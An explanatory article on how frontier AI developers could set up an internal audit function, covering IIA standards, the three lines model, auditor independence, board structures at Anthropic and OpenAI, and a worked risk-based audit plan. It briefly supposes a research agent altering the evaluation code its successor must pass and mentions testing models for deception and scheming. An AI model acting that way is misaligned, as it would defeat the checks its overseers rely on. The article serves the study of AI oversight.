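# Internal audit functions for AI developers

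## What internal audit is and why it is proposed for AI developers

An internal audit function is a unit inside a company that evaluates the company's governance, risk management and controls. Its members usually work for the company but do not report to the managers whose work they examine. The unit's head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board of directors, in most companies through the board's audit committee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions.

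A control is any step meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as a required sign-off before a company releases a model. Assurance is an evidence-based conclusion about whether controls are adequate, made by someone who is not responsible for the work. *Glossary Comparison* (2024), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional association that writes the field's standards, defines assurance as a statement about an activity measured against "established criteria". An auditor therefore needs a written account of what should happen before checking whether it did. Any shortfall against the criteria is called a "finding". Internal auditors also give advice, but they may not take over a manager's responsibilities while doing so.

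At an AI developer, many of the criteria would come from the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might need stronger filters and tighter security before release.

### Two senses of the term

Outside corporate governance, people use "internal audit" for almost any audit that a company carries out on itself. Within corporate governance, the term refers to a specific unit in the company. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, uses the term only in this second sense and argues that AI companies should have such a unit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive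 tasks.) The distinction matters because a company can do plenty of audits on itself without having this unit.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "internal audit" broadly. In its framework, a team of employees examines an AI product during development, before launch, and compares it with the company's own AI principles. The work has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors work out what the product is for and whom it might harm, find out who built it and how, gather the documents, and test the risks they have ranked highest. The paper gives two hypothetical examples. One is a smile detector for photo booths, where the worst outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer. The other is a screening tool for child abuse, where a false alarm may split up a family and a missed case may lead to a child's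 death. The audit can contribute to a decision to drop a product.

This is serious scrutiny, but it differs from what a corporate internal audit function does. The auditors report mainly to people inside the company who can act on the results, such as product teams, and may write some of the missing documents themselves. That would be a problem for a corporate internal auditor, because under the IIA's Three Lines Model the function declines to give assurance on activities it was recently responsible for. Raji and colleagues also leave aside how a company decides which systems to audit. That choice is central to the corporate function, where the chief audit executive proposes a plan and the board approves it.

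ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has an "internal audit" clause that also fits the broad sense. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition of it. Clause 9.2 requires an organisation to audit its AI management system at planned intervals, to check whether the system conforms to the organisation's own requirements and to the standard, and whether it works in practice. The auditors must be objective and impartial, but their results go to "relevant managers" and then into a review by top management. The audit still counts as internal if an outside firm carries it out on the organisation's behalf. A developer could therefore satisfy the clause with a yearly audit by a hired consultant who reports to the head of the AI programme. Certification under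 the standard is not evidence that a company has an internal audit function, though a company that has one could use it to meet the clause.

"Internal audit" can have an even looser meaning. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the 2024 version of his paper, Schuett mentions a classification by Birhane and colleagues that counts auditors as internal if they have a contract with the company. By that definition, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would be an internal auditor of the developers that commission it.

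### The three lines

Companies usually describe internal audit's place in the organization using a scheme of three "lines". People in the first line run an activity and own its risks. People in the second line support them with expertise, monitor what they do and challenge it. Internal audit is the third line and, unlike the first two, is not part of management. The lines are roles and need not match departments, so one team can hold both first- and second-line roles.

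Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The research team runs a capability evaluation: it writes a set of questions, tests the model on them and concludes that the model stays below the level at which the safety framework requires extra safeguards. The researchers are the first line of defense because they are building the model and managing its risks is part of their job. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) maps the three lines onto AI companies and assigns the lowest level of this responsibility at a research lab to the research leads.

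A risk team, the second line, then reviews the result. It checks whether the questions were hard enough, whether the researchers made a real effort to draw out what the model can do or stopped at its first refusal, and whether the version they tested is the one customers will get. The risk team can have the researchers rerun the test.

Internal auditors later review how the risk team works. They might take the last six releases and check when the risk team received each evaluation, what it objected to, and whether any objection changed anything. Suppose they find that in two of the six cases the results arrived after the release, and that the risk team only ever saw a summary written by the researchers. The auditors would then report to the board that the company's documented challenge step does not work reliably. They would not need to judge whether the model is dangerous.

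The division is less strict than this suggests. Schuett thinks that auditors with enough technical skill could test for themselves whether a model tends to deceive its evaluators, and could commission an outside team to attack the company's security. Even then, the purpose would be to check whether the company's own methods are sound.

The fault in the example is familiar from other industries. In his 2022 article, Schuett collects criticisms of the three lines model, many of them from finance. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people seeking profit, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Critics also say that extra layers create a false sense of security. As Davies and Zhivitskaya put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett takes these criticisms as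 reasons to implement the model carefully rather than reject it.

The model's origin is uncertain, but Schuett dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and finds the first explicit mentions in 2003, in a report by Britain's financial regulator and a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators started to recommend it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had implemented the model.

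The Three Lines Model was originally called "three lines of defense". The IIA (2020) shortened the name in an update, and replaced that paper with a new statement on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, questions the new statement's description of second-line roles as providing "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". He points out that information security, finance and many other functions do this while also running their own operations. He adds that IIA leaders told him in 2013 that they meant the model to explain internal audit's relations with everyone else, not to serve as a framework for companies to adopt. Schuett's 2022 article, by contrast, suggests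 that AI companies should adopt it.

Marks's complaint applies fairly well to AI developers. A safety team that builds a filter, tests it and then advises on whether to release the model does both first- and second-line work. Assigning such a team to a single line may be impossible, but keeping it separate from internal audit is easier.

### How internal audit differs from other safety work

Several groups already check things at AI developers. Whether any of them counts as internal audit usually depends on who is responsible for the work being examined, who receives the report and what the report concludes.

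| Group | Responsibility | Main recipient of the report | Typical conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Builds safeguards and runs tests | Research and product leaders | This model needs these safeguards |
| Compliance department | Advises managers on rules and monitors adherence | Senior managers, sometimes also the board | The company does or does not meet this rule |
| Red team | Attacks a model or system to find weaknesses | The team that asked for the attack | These attacks succeeded |
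| External evaluator | Runs its own tests from outside the company | The developer, sometimes also the public | This model can or cannot do this dangerous thing |
| Internal audit | Evaluates the company's controls and runs none of them | The board, and managers as well | The controls are or are not adequate |

Compliance is the hardest function to tell apart from internal audit, because a chief compliance officer or chief risk officer may also have a direct line to the board. The IIA does not object to this, but it still counts both roles as second line because their advice and challenge are part of how managers make decisions. Whatever the organisation chart shows, they are therefore "never fully independent from management".

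A red team can be as skeptical as an auditor. Schuett mentions Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which as of 2024 had an explicit mandate to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail (alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend). But showing that one technique fails does not establish whether the company would have noticed the failure, told the right people and acted.

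External evaluators have the advantage of being outside the company, but they see less of it. Schuett writes that external audits typically capture a single point in time, while internal auditors work continuously and can observe things like norms and culture. Developers may also withhold sensitive research from outsiders. He wants developers to use both, with external audit complementing internal audit.

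Schuett also contrasts internal audit with institutional review boards, the committees that vet proposed research on human subjects. In his summary, internal auditors "supervise the supervisors", which review boards do not do. For example, if a risk team oversees the researchers, the auditors oversee the risk team.

### The problem and the proposal

A board of directors is responsible for overseeing risk, but its outside directors work part-time, and most of what the board knows about risk comes from the executives it oversees. An executive whose career would benefit from a launch may play down the dangers, even without meaning to mislead. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the agent (here the executives) knows more than the principal (the board) and has somewhat different interests. Schuett's proposal would give the board a second source of information. The chief risk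 officer would report how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive would report how far the board can trust that account, for instance by warning that the method behind it is flawed.

People lower in the company face the same pressure. Schuett observes that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it during training, and that they have strong incentives to move quickly. In 2024 the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved would have a reason to decide that the safeguards were good enough. A company could therefore follow the wording of its framework without achieving the framework's purpose.

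Schuett lists five governance challenges: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop a deployed model from causing harm, models spread quickly, their risks are hard to assess, and as of 2024 developers mostly did not follow established practice in risk governance. An audit unit can help most with the last two. Auditors can also check whether the company looks sensibly for dangerous capabilities, though they cannot make those capabilities predictable.

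Gomez and colleagues find that the checks developers already commission are confined to narrow technical areas. METR tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill at cyberattacks. Security certificates cover some other areas. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance on company-wide governance or on whether developers kept to their safety frameworks. The external checks also largely excluded companies' own use of powerful models before release.

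The proposal developed over about three years. When Schuett applied the three lines to AI companies in 2022, he found only brief earlier suggestions, including a short section in a blog post by the accounting firm PwC. His 2023 paper focused on the third line and argued that each "AGI lab" should set up a team, independent of senior management, to assess its risk management continually and report to the board. He concluded from public documents that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and most other public companies had internal audit teams, but that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to (Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet). He also cited a survey of 51 experts from AGI labs, academia and civil society, in which 86% agreed that such labs should have an internal audit team. The survey measured opinion among people close to the subject and did not test whether internal audit works.

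The 2023 paper included a blueprint for setting up the team and a list of its day-to-day tasks. In the 2024 version, for the journal *Risk Analysis*, Schuett replaced "AGI labs" with "frontier AI developers", meaning organisations that build the most capable general-purpose models. He also added the list of governance challenges, but left the practical set-up to later research.

Gomez and colleagues took up that proposal in a December 2025 paper from the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact. They ask which risks the unit should cover, whether its staff should come from inside or outside the company, how often it should audit, and how much sensitive information its auditors should see. They also connect the proposal to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories must assign responsibility for assurance on their risk management processes and ensure that the results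 reach the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets companies decide who provides this assurance. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an internal team with a similar task.

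## Independence and the two reporting lines

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) is the usual reference for what makes internal audit independent of management. The standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the online edition, *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). They are the profession's own rules and bind auditors, but a company's board can decline to carry out the role they set for it.

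The IIA distinguishes independence from objectivity, two ideas that people often confuse. Independence applies to the audit unit and means that nothing in its position, such as who controls its budget, should bias its work. Objectivity applies to the individual auditor's judgement, and the IIA defines it as "an unbiased mental attitude".

Independence and objectivity can fail separately. Suppose an audit unit reports straight to the board, but the auditor who reviews a capability evaluation is married to the researcher who ran it. The unit is independent, but the auditor's objectivity is in doubt, and the company can solve the problem by assigning the review to someone else. Now suppose the head of research sets the audit unit's budget. The auditor may be objective, but the head of research can shrink the unit after an unwelcome report. Replacing the auditor would not help, because the head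 of research would still control the budget.

### What the board has to do

A chief audit executive cannot make the unit independent alone, because the board makes most of the decisions that affect its independence. The IIA therefore lists "essential conditions" for the board and senior management alongside its requirements for auditors. The board approves the audit plan, the budget and the audit charter, which sets the unit's mandate, access and reporting lines. It also authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and executives may give their views on both decisions.

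Senior management handles the chief audit executive's pay and performance review, and the board gives its views. In *Audit Committee Guide*, Lipton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), who are lawyers advising US listed companies, recommend a larger role for the board. They think its audit committee should have the final say over who leads internal audit, take part in that person's performance reviews, and look at both the level and the structure of the pay. The stricter advice seems right for an AI developer, because an executive who cannot dismiss an auditor can still cut the auditor's bonus after a report that delays a launch.

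The board must also work with senior management to give auditors unrestricted access to the data, records, staff and premises that their mandate requires. At an AI developer, this would presumably include evaluation logs, internal messages about release decisions, and unreleased models.

Independence also requires the board to meet the chief audit executive from time to time without senior management in the room. The IIA recommends at least one such meeting a year and calls quarterly meetings a leading practice. A developer can release several models in a year, so an annual meeting could easily come too late to affect any of them. The chief audit executive should normally tell senior management that the meeting took place, unless it concerned misconduct by a senior manager.

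At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the unit is independent and report any incident that may have compromised its independence. The IIA's examples of interference include executives handing over information late, restricting access to people or records, trying to narrow a scope the board has approved, or pressing auditors to change a finding. A budget cut that leaves the unit unable to do its job also counts. If a disagreement between the chief audit executive and senior management about an audit hampers the unit's work, the board must get the facts so that it can decide whether to step in.

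The IIA has little power over a board that refuses to meet a condition in its Standards. The chief audit executive must explain, with examples, how the refusal could affect the unit's work, and should look for another way to achieve the same thing. If there is none, the chief audit executive may conclude that the unit cannot conform to the Standards. The chief audit executive should then record why and make the record available to the outside assessor who reviews the unit at least every five years. The assessor's results go to the board. A developer whose directors never met their auditors in private would lose the right to claim conformance, but the public might never find out.

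### Functional and administrative reporting

The chief audit executive reports functionally to the board and administratively to an executive. Functional reporting covers the mandate, the plan, the budget, the audit results and the chief's appointment. Administrative reporting covers daily matters such as expenses and staff administration. The IIA considers it leading practice for the administrative line to run to the chief executive officer.

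Reporting to an executive as well as to the board's audit committee helps auditors get access and information. If they answered only to the committee, its part-time directors would not be on hand to get them accounts on the evaluation servers, or to tell a busy research lead to answer their questions this week. The auditors would also miss the meetings where executives discuss next month's release, and might not learn of it until it reached customers. The IIA similarly reasons that the administrative line gives auditors access to senior management and enough standing to challenge what they hear there.

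Because the unit reports to an executive on administrative matters, management keeps some hold over it. The two lines also overlap. The IIA's examples of administrative matters include the processes for approving the unit's budgets and for reviewing the audit chief's performance, although the board approves the budget too. A careful charter would settle the overlap, for instance by letting the executive process the budget but not cut it without the board's consent.

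### A chief audit executive who reports to the finance chief

The IIA accepts an administrative line to a senior officer other than the chief executive if the company adds suitable safeguards. As an example of what can go wrong, it describes a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer (CFO) and audits the treasury, which the CFO runs. This conflict arises only in audits of areas the CFO runs.

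For safety audits, reporting to the finance chief is less of a conflict than reporting to the head of research, or even the head of safety, because a finance chief does not usually run capability evaluations or decide which safeguards a model needs. Some conflict remains, because the finance chief gives investors revenue forecasts that depend on releases, and may control the computing budget that safety tests draw on. If so, auditors checking whether the safety team received the computing power it was promised would be reviewing their own boss's decisions, as they would in an audit of the treasury.

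Reporting to the chief executive is harder to assess. The IIA's warning about auditing an activity managed by one's administrative boss expressly excludes the chief executive, probably because a chief executive is responsible for everything, and without the exception nobody who reported to one could audit anything. But a chief executive at an AI developer may personally operate one of its most important controls. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how this works at OpenAI. An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An auditor who checked whether that decision followed the safety framework would be checking their administrative boss. The auditor's independence would then depend entirely on the functional reporting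 line to the board, so the board should probably commission the audit itself and receive the report no later than the chief executive does.

### A safety researcher who becomes an auditor

People who understand capability evaluations well enough to audit them have often built some. The IIA presumes that auditors' objectivity is impaired when they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, because they may overlook mistakes in their own work (self-review bias). Suppose a researcher who designed a developer's biological-weapons evaluation joins its audit unit in January. The researcher could immediately audit other areas, such as how the company protects its model weights (the files that contain a trained model), but would have to wait until the following January to audit the biological-weapons evaluation.

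Even then, the researcher may not be able to audit the evaluation objectively. The IIA also tells auditors to refrain from assessing specific activities for which they were previously responsible, and sets no time limit on this. How much of the researcher's work is still in use is a better guide than how long ago they did it. If the company still uses the question set that the researcher wrote, an audit of the evaluation is an audit of the researcher's own work, however many months have passed. If another team has since replaced the questions and the method, a year may be more than enough.

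The IIA lists close personal relationships outside work as a possible conflict of interest, and warns of familiarity bias, where an auditor relies on past experience instead of checking. A former member of a small safety team may know which colleagues are careful and so test their work less. An auditor who hopes to return to research in two years would also hesitate to embarrass a future manager. The 12-month rule covers only past jobs, so the general duty to avoid conflicts of interest has to cover future ones.

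Internal audit can still hire researchers. An auditor with a conflict must disclose it to the chief audit executive or a supervisor. The chief audit executive can assign someone else, postpone the audit, change its scope or bring in an outside firm. A researcher who becomes an auditor can still explain to colleagues how the evaluation works, as any other member of the research team would, as long as someone else draws the conclusion. But in a three-person unit, there may be no one else who can follow the explanation.

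### An auditor with most of their pay in shares

Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. An auditor with a $300,000 salary and $3 million in shares might find a serious flaw in an evaluation, and fixing the flaw might delay a release by two months. If the delay cut the share price by 5%, reporting the flaw would cost the auditor $150,000, or half a year's salary.

Under the IIA's rules on objectivity, investments can create a conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, and measuring an auditor's performance by the revenue growth of the activity under review may impair objectivity. The rules do not mention share-based pay. Lipton and colleagues are more direct, writing that most forms of incentive pay tied to stock price, sales or other financial measures potentially create a conflict of interest for an internal auditor.

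An auditor who owns shares also loses money when the company releases something bad. Schuett mentions that Alphabet's shares lost 9% of their value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. An auditor with Alphabet shares would have had good reason to want more testing. But this incentive applies only to failures that investors notice while the auditor still holds the shares. It is much weaker for harm that falls on outsiders or appears years later. If nobody outside the company knows about a near miss, owning shares gives the auditor a reason to stay silent, since the price won't fall if investors never find out.

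The simplest remedy is to pay auditors the value of a normal share grant in cash, on terms that the audit committee approves. This would keep the job attractive without tying the auditor's wealth to the next launch. Auditors who already hold shares from an earlier job at the company are a harder case. They should at least disclose the holding, and a chief audit executive whose objectivity is in question must disclose this to the board.

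### A board whose members the founders can replace

Reporting to the board protects internal audit's independence only if the board is itself independent of the executives. If founders run a company and also choose its directors, the functional reporting line leads back to the people being audited. When a company's governing structure does not support independence, the IIA requires the chief audit executive to document which features limit it and what safeguards might help.

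Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, is a partial example. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that issuing new stock cannot dilute this share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, public shareholders cannot outvote founders who agree with one another.

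Through their share, the founders control only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove the other four directors. On paper, the founders cannot replace those four, who could therefore protect a chief audit executive whom the executives wanted to remove.

How well this would work depends on details that are less reassuring. Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. Stokel-Walker notes that the founders helped to select the first trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reports that trustees now choose their own successors and that the trust agreement is not public. In early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant.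 The vacancy reduced the trust's majority to a three-three split, and the rules then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could not order executives to fix a problem that an auditor had found, though they could replace directors who ignored it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares with votes on a few limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, an auditor on Anthropic's staff could have a small say in overruling the trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's board.

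A charter could reduce these problems by requiring the consent of the trust's directors before anyone removes the chief audit executive, and by letting the chief audit executive speak to the trustees directly. The IIA's definition of "board" allows this, since it can cover more than one governing body in an organisation that has several. A stock exchange listing does not guarantee an internal audit function, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one but Nasdaq does not. Lipton and colleagues report that Nasdaq considered such a rule in 2013 and withdrew it after broad opposition from smaller companies.

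Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This makes the committee a natural recipient for safety audits, because it could act on the findings. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A chief audit executive who reported to the committee as well as the company's board would have at least one senior contact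 with no seat on the company's board.

OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about any of these formal powers. On 17 November 2023, its board used its authority to dismiss Altman. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. Still, a chief audit executive who had relied on those directors for protection would have lost most of them within days.

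### Can an employee be independent?

Some people would argue that none of these refinements can make auditors independent of the company that pays their salaries. Lipton and colleagues partly agree, and see weaknesses "inherent in the internal audit function" because its members are usually employees. Schuett writes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and cites several studies of how hard it is for auditors to remain independent.

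One reply is that independence comes in degrees. An external audit firm also takes its fee from the company it audits. Lipton and colleagues advise audit committees to arrange the hiring so that the firm understands that the committee is its client, and they warn that an unusually high fee may raise questions about the firm's independence. Internal auditors have similar safeguards. A government inspector would depend less on the company's money but would know less about how the company works. The board needs to know whether an auditor is independent enough for a particular conclusion. An employee with the board's protection can credibly report that two evaluation results arrived after the models were released, but is much less credible on whether the founders are running the company recklessly.

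Another reply is that internal audit serves the board and was never meant to be independent on the public's behalf. The IIA's rules bar auditors from disclosing confidential information to unauthorised parties unless they have a legal or professional duty to do so. If a board learns that the safeguards are weak and releases the model anyway, internal audit has done its job without making the public safer.

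This reply concedes much of the objection. The IIA claims somewhat more, since it says that internal auditing also helps an organisation serve the public interest. That is plausible when the board and the public want the same thing. With a dangerous AI model they may not, because investors profit from an early release while outsiders bear much of the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have narrowed this gap on paper by becoming public benefit corporations. Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. An auditor there would serve a board with a legal duty to consider outsiders, though the directors decide how much weight to give them. Schuett does not think such voluntary arrangements are enough. He thinks developers should not be able to "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually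 be necessary, perhaps including a legal duty to have an internal audit function.

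## What the unit would audit and in what order

An audit unit can plan its work by risk, spending most of its time where a failure would do the most harm and the company's controls look weakest. Some units instead cover every department in rotation, but a strict rotation gives the expenses system as much attention as the weapons evaluations, so even an independent unit can miss the company's worst problems.

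### How auditors make a plan

The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* describes the usual method. Auditors start by learning how the company works, reading strategy papers, board minutes and earlier audit reports, and talking to everyone from directors to the staff who do the work. At an AI developer, the safety framework and the release schedule would be obvious places to begin. Informal conversations help too, because people sometimes mention problems they would not raise in a meeting.

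The auditors then identify what could go wrong. Many companies keep a list of their risks, called a risk register, but auditors should rely on it only after checking that the company's risk management works. Gomez and colleagues give a sample register for an AI developer. Three risks score 15: misuse of a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, theft of model weights by a state, and help with building weapons of mass destruction. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8. These scores are illustrative, and a real company's ranking might differ.

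The next step is to define the audit universe, the list of everything in the company that internal audit could examine. Gomez and colleagues build theirs by tracing how a risk would turn into harm. For example, to prevent outsiders from using the company's model in a cyberattack, evaluators have to notice that the model can help with one, and someone has to weigh that ability when deciding whether to release it. Filters then have to block harmful answers, monitoring has to detect attackers who get past the filters, and a response team has to stop them. A control could fail at any of these five points, so each goes on the list. Some will matter for several risks, since the same response team might also deal with a theft of the model's weights.

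The IIA suggests dividing up the company the way management already does, because this makes coordination with other teams easier. The Chartered IIA's *Risk assessments and prioritisation of internal audit work* quotes its code for financial firms, under which internal audit should form its "own judgement" on how to divide the company. The code's approach seems safer for an AI developer. An audit list that followed the organisation chart could easily omit AI agents that run experiments for several teams, because no single manager is responsible for them.

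To rank the areas, auditors estimate both inherent risk, which is the risk if the company did nothing about it, and residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company's controls are applied. Managers tend to think in terms of residual risk, but auditors cannot assume that the controls work. Auditors commonly score a risk by rating its impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and combining the two. The IIA advises giving impact more weight than likelihood. That makes sense for AI, where some of the worst outcomes have never happened and might get a low rating for likelihood.

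The chief audit executive then works out how many audits the staff can do, drafts a plan and discusses it with senior managers before taking it to the board. The managers may know about a reorganisation or a launch that the auditors have missed, but they may also try to talk the auditors out of an awkward audit. The chief audit executive must tell the board which high-risk areas the plan leaves out and why, but the board would learn more if it could also see what changed after the managers commented on the draft.

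### Three levels of audit

Gomez and colleagues sort the audits an AI developer might need into three levels. A model-level audit examines what the model does, for example whether a cyber evaluation measures its real skill, or whether filters still block harmful answers when users try hard to get around them. A system-level audit examines the technology and teams around the model, such as the access controls on its weights. A governance-level audit examines how decisions are made, including who may approve a release, what they knew at the time, and whether anyone could overrule them.

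Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they rate high on cost and friction because they need scarce specialists and can hold up a release. Their conclusions also go out of date fastest. A filter that blocks every known trick in March may fail in May, after users find a new one. System-level audits rate medium on cost, friction and how quickly their conclusions go out of date. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work, and access controls change more slowly than models do. Governance-level audits rate low on all three, because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, and companies seldom change who makes the decisions.

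These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The low ones for governance look too low, given how fast OpenAI's board changed in November 2023. An audit of whether a chief executive had ignored a safety warning would need few specialists, but it could cause a lot of friction.

Doing only governance-level audits could save a company money, but it risks missing problems in how the company operates. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have missed the problem.

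Model-level audits have a large gap, because even good filters do not stop someone who steals the weights and runs the model without them. A system-level audit might find that monitoring catches most people who get past the filters, but it would not establish how many people get past them or whether the company should have released the model at all.

Gomez and colleagues therefore favour combining the levels. They expect the total cost to be high but the friction only medium, because a company can schedule the parts to disrupt fewer releases. Problems at one level can also show up at another. For instance, if the monitoring team's records contain many harmful answers, the filters are probably failing.

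The case for combining audit levels gets stronger as models improve. While a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, a good evaluation showing this may be enough to justify releasing it. Once the model can help, safety depends on filters, security and people's decisions, and a model-level audit covers only the filters.

### An audit universe for an AI developer

Nine subjects would probably cover most of the safety risks at a frontier developer. One is capability evaluations, because if an evaluation is too easy on the model, the company could apply the wrong safeguards without breaking its own rules. Another is the isolation of test environments. Evaluators who test a model's hacking skill may give it real tools and let it attack practice systems, so a gap in the isolation could let it reach computers outside the test.

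Developers also use new models before releasing them, possibly without the filters that customers will get. Auditors would ask who has access, what they use the models for and whether anyone monitors that use. AI agents that do research need a separate entry. Such an agent may write training code, run experiments and summarise the results for a person who has little time to check them. Auditors would mainly ask what the agent can change without approval. An agent with permission to edit the evaluation code could, by accident or otherwise, alter the test that its successor has to pass.

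Auditors should check release decisions as they would a risk team's reviews, looking at whether results arrived in time and whether objections had any effect. They would also compare the company's public safety claims with its own records. If the company has publicly reported that outside experts tested the final model, auditors would use the records to confirm that the experts did not get an earlier version.

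After release, the company depends on monitoring its deployed models and responding to incidents. Monitoring is of little use if nobody reads the alerts at weekends, and a response team needs someone with the authority to cut off a customer or withdraw a model at any hour. The security of model weights matters throughout, because someone could steal them as soon as they exist. The unit could audit safety culture separately or as part of every audit.

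### A worked example

Suppose a developer divides these nine subjects into 24 areas, each small enough for one engagement. Its unit has eight auditors, not counting the chief audit executive, who spends most of the year managing. From a full-time year of 2,080 hours, each auditor has about 1,500 left for audits after leave, training, meetings and follow-up on old findings, or 12,000 in total for the unit. The chief audit executive reserves a quarter of that total, 3,000 hours, for urgent reviews. At 600 hours an engagement, the remaining 9,000 hours are enough for 15 of the 24 areas.

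Six hundred hours per audit may be too few. The sample plan in Gomez and colleagues allows 80 to 100 days for each audit, which is 640 to 800 hours if each day is eight hours of one person's work. At 800 hours per audit, the unit could cover only 11 areas.

The auditors rate each area from 1 to 5 on how much harm a failure could do, and from 1 to 5 on how likely the current controls are to fail. They multiply the two ratings, giving them equal weight for simplicity. The table shows the scores in brackets.

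| Subject | Areas to audit this year | Areas left out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Autonomy and deception (20); biological weapons (15) | Cyberattacks (16); chemical and nuclear weapons (10) |
| Release decisions | New models (15) | Exceptions to the safety framework (9); updates to released models (8) |
| Security of model weights | Outside attackers (15); staff access (15) | Cloud suppliers (8) |
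| Internal use of unreleased models | Monitoring of use (20); who gets access (16) | None |
| Isolation of test environments | Capability tests (16) | Training runs (8) |
| Incident response | Stopping the harm (12) | Keeping records for investigators (9) |
| Monitoring of deployed models | Detecting misuse (16); filters (12) | Vetting customers (9) |
| Public safety claims | Published model reports (12) | Statements to business customers (6) |
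| AI agents that do research | Permissions (20); human review of their work (16); emergency shutdown (10) | None |

The plan includes 14 of the 15 areas that score 12 or more. The chief audit executive leaves out cyberattack evaluations, which score 16, because an outside team reviewed them two months ago and the executive has checked that team's work and is willing to rely on it. The executive replaces them with the emergency shutdown of research agents. It scores only 10, but that score depends on the research team's belief that the shutdown works, and nobody has tried it during a real experiment.

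By approving this plan, the board accepts that nobody independent will check eight areas for a year, and that it is relying on an outside team for the ninth. The scores understate some of these gaps. In a sample audit finding that Gomez and colleagues wrote, a company's normal data-retention rules had deleted key records of an incident before investigators could study them. A company with that problem might stop an attack and never learn how it happened. The auditors could narrow this gap with little extra work by checking record-keeping while they audit the rest of incident response. They could also check a few exceptions to the safety framework while auditing the release of new models.

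Later years would be harder. The IIA suggests, as an example, auditing high-risk areas at least once a year or every 12 to 18 months, moderate ones every 19 to 24 months, and low-risk ones every 25 to 36 months or not at all. In the worked example, 12 of the 24 areas score 15 or more. Auditing all of those every year would leave only three engagements for the other 12 areas, so each would be audited once every four years. Auditing the other 12 every two years would bring the total to 18 engagements a year, which would take ten auditors if the unit kept the same reserve. The chief audit executive can give the board a list of the audits the unit would do with more staff, so that the directors know which audits they are choosing not to pay for.

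### How often to audit

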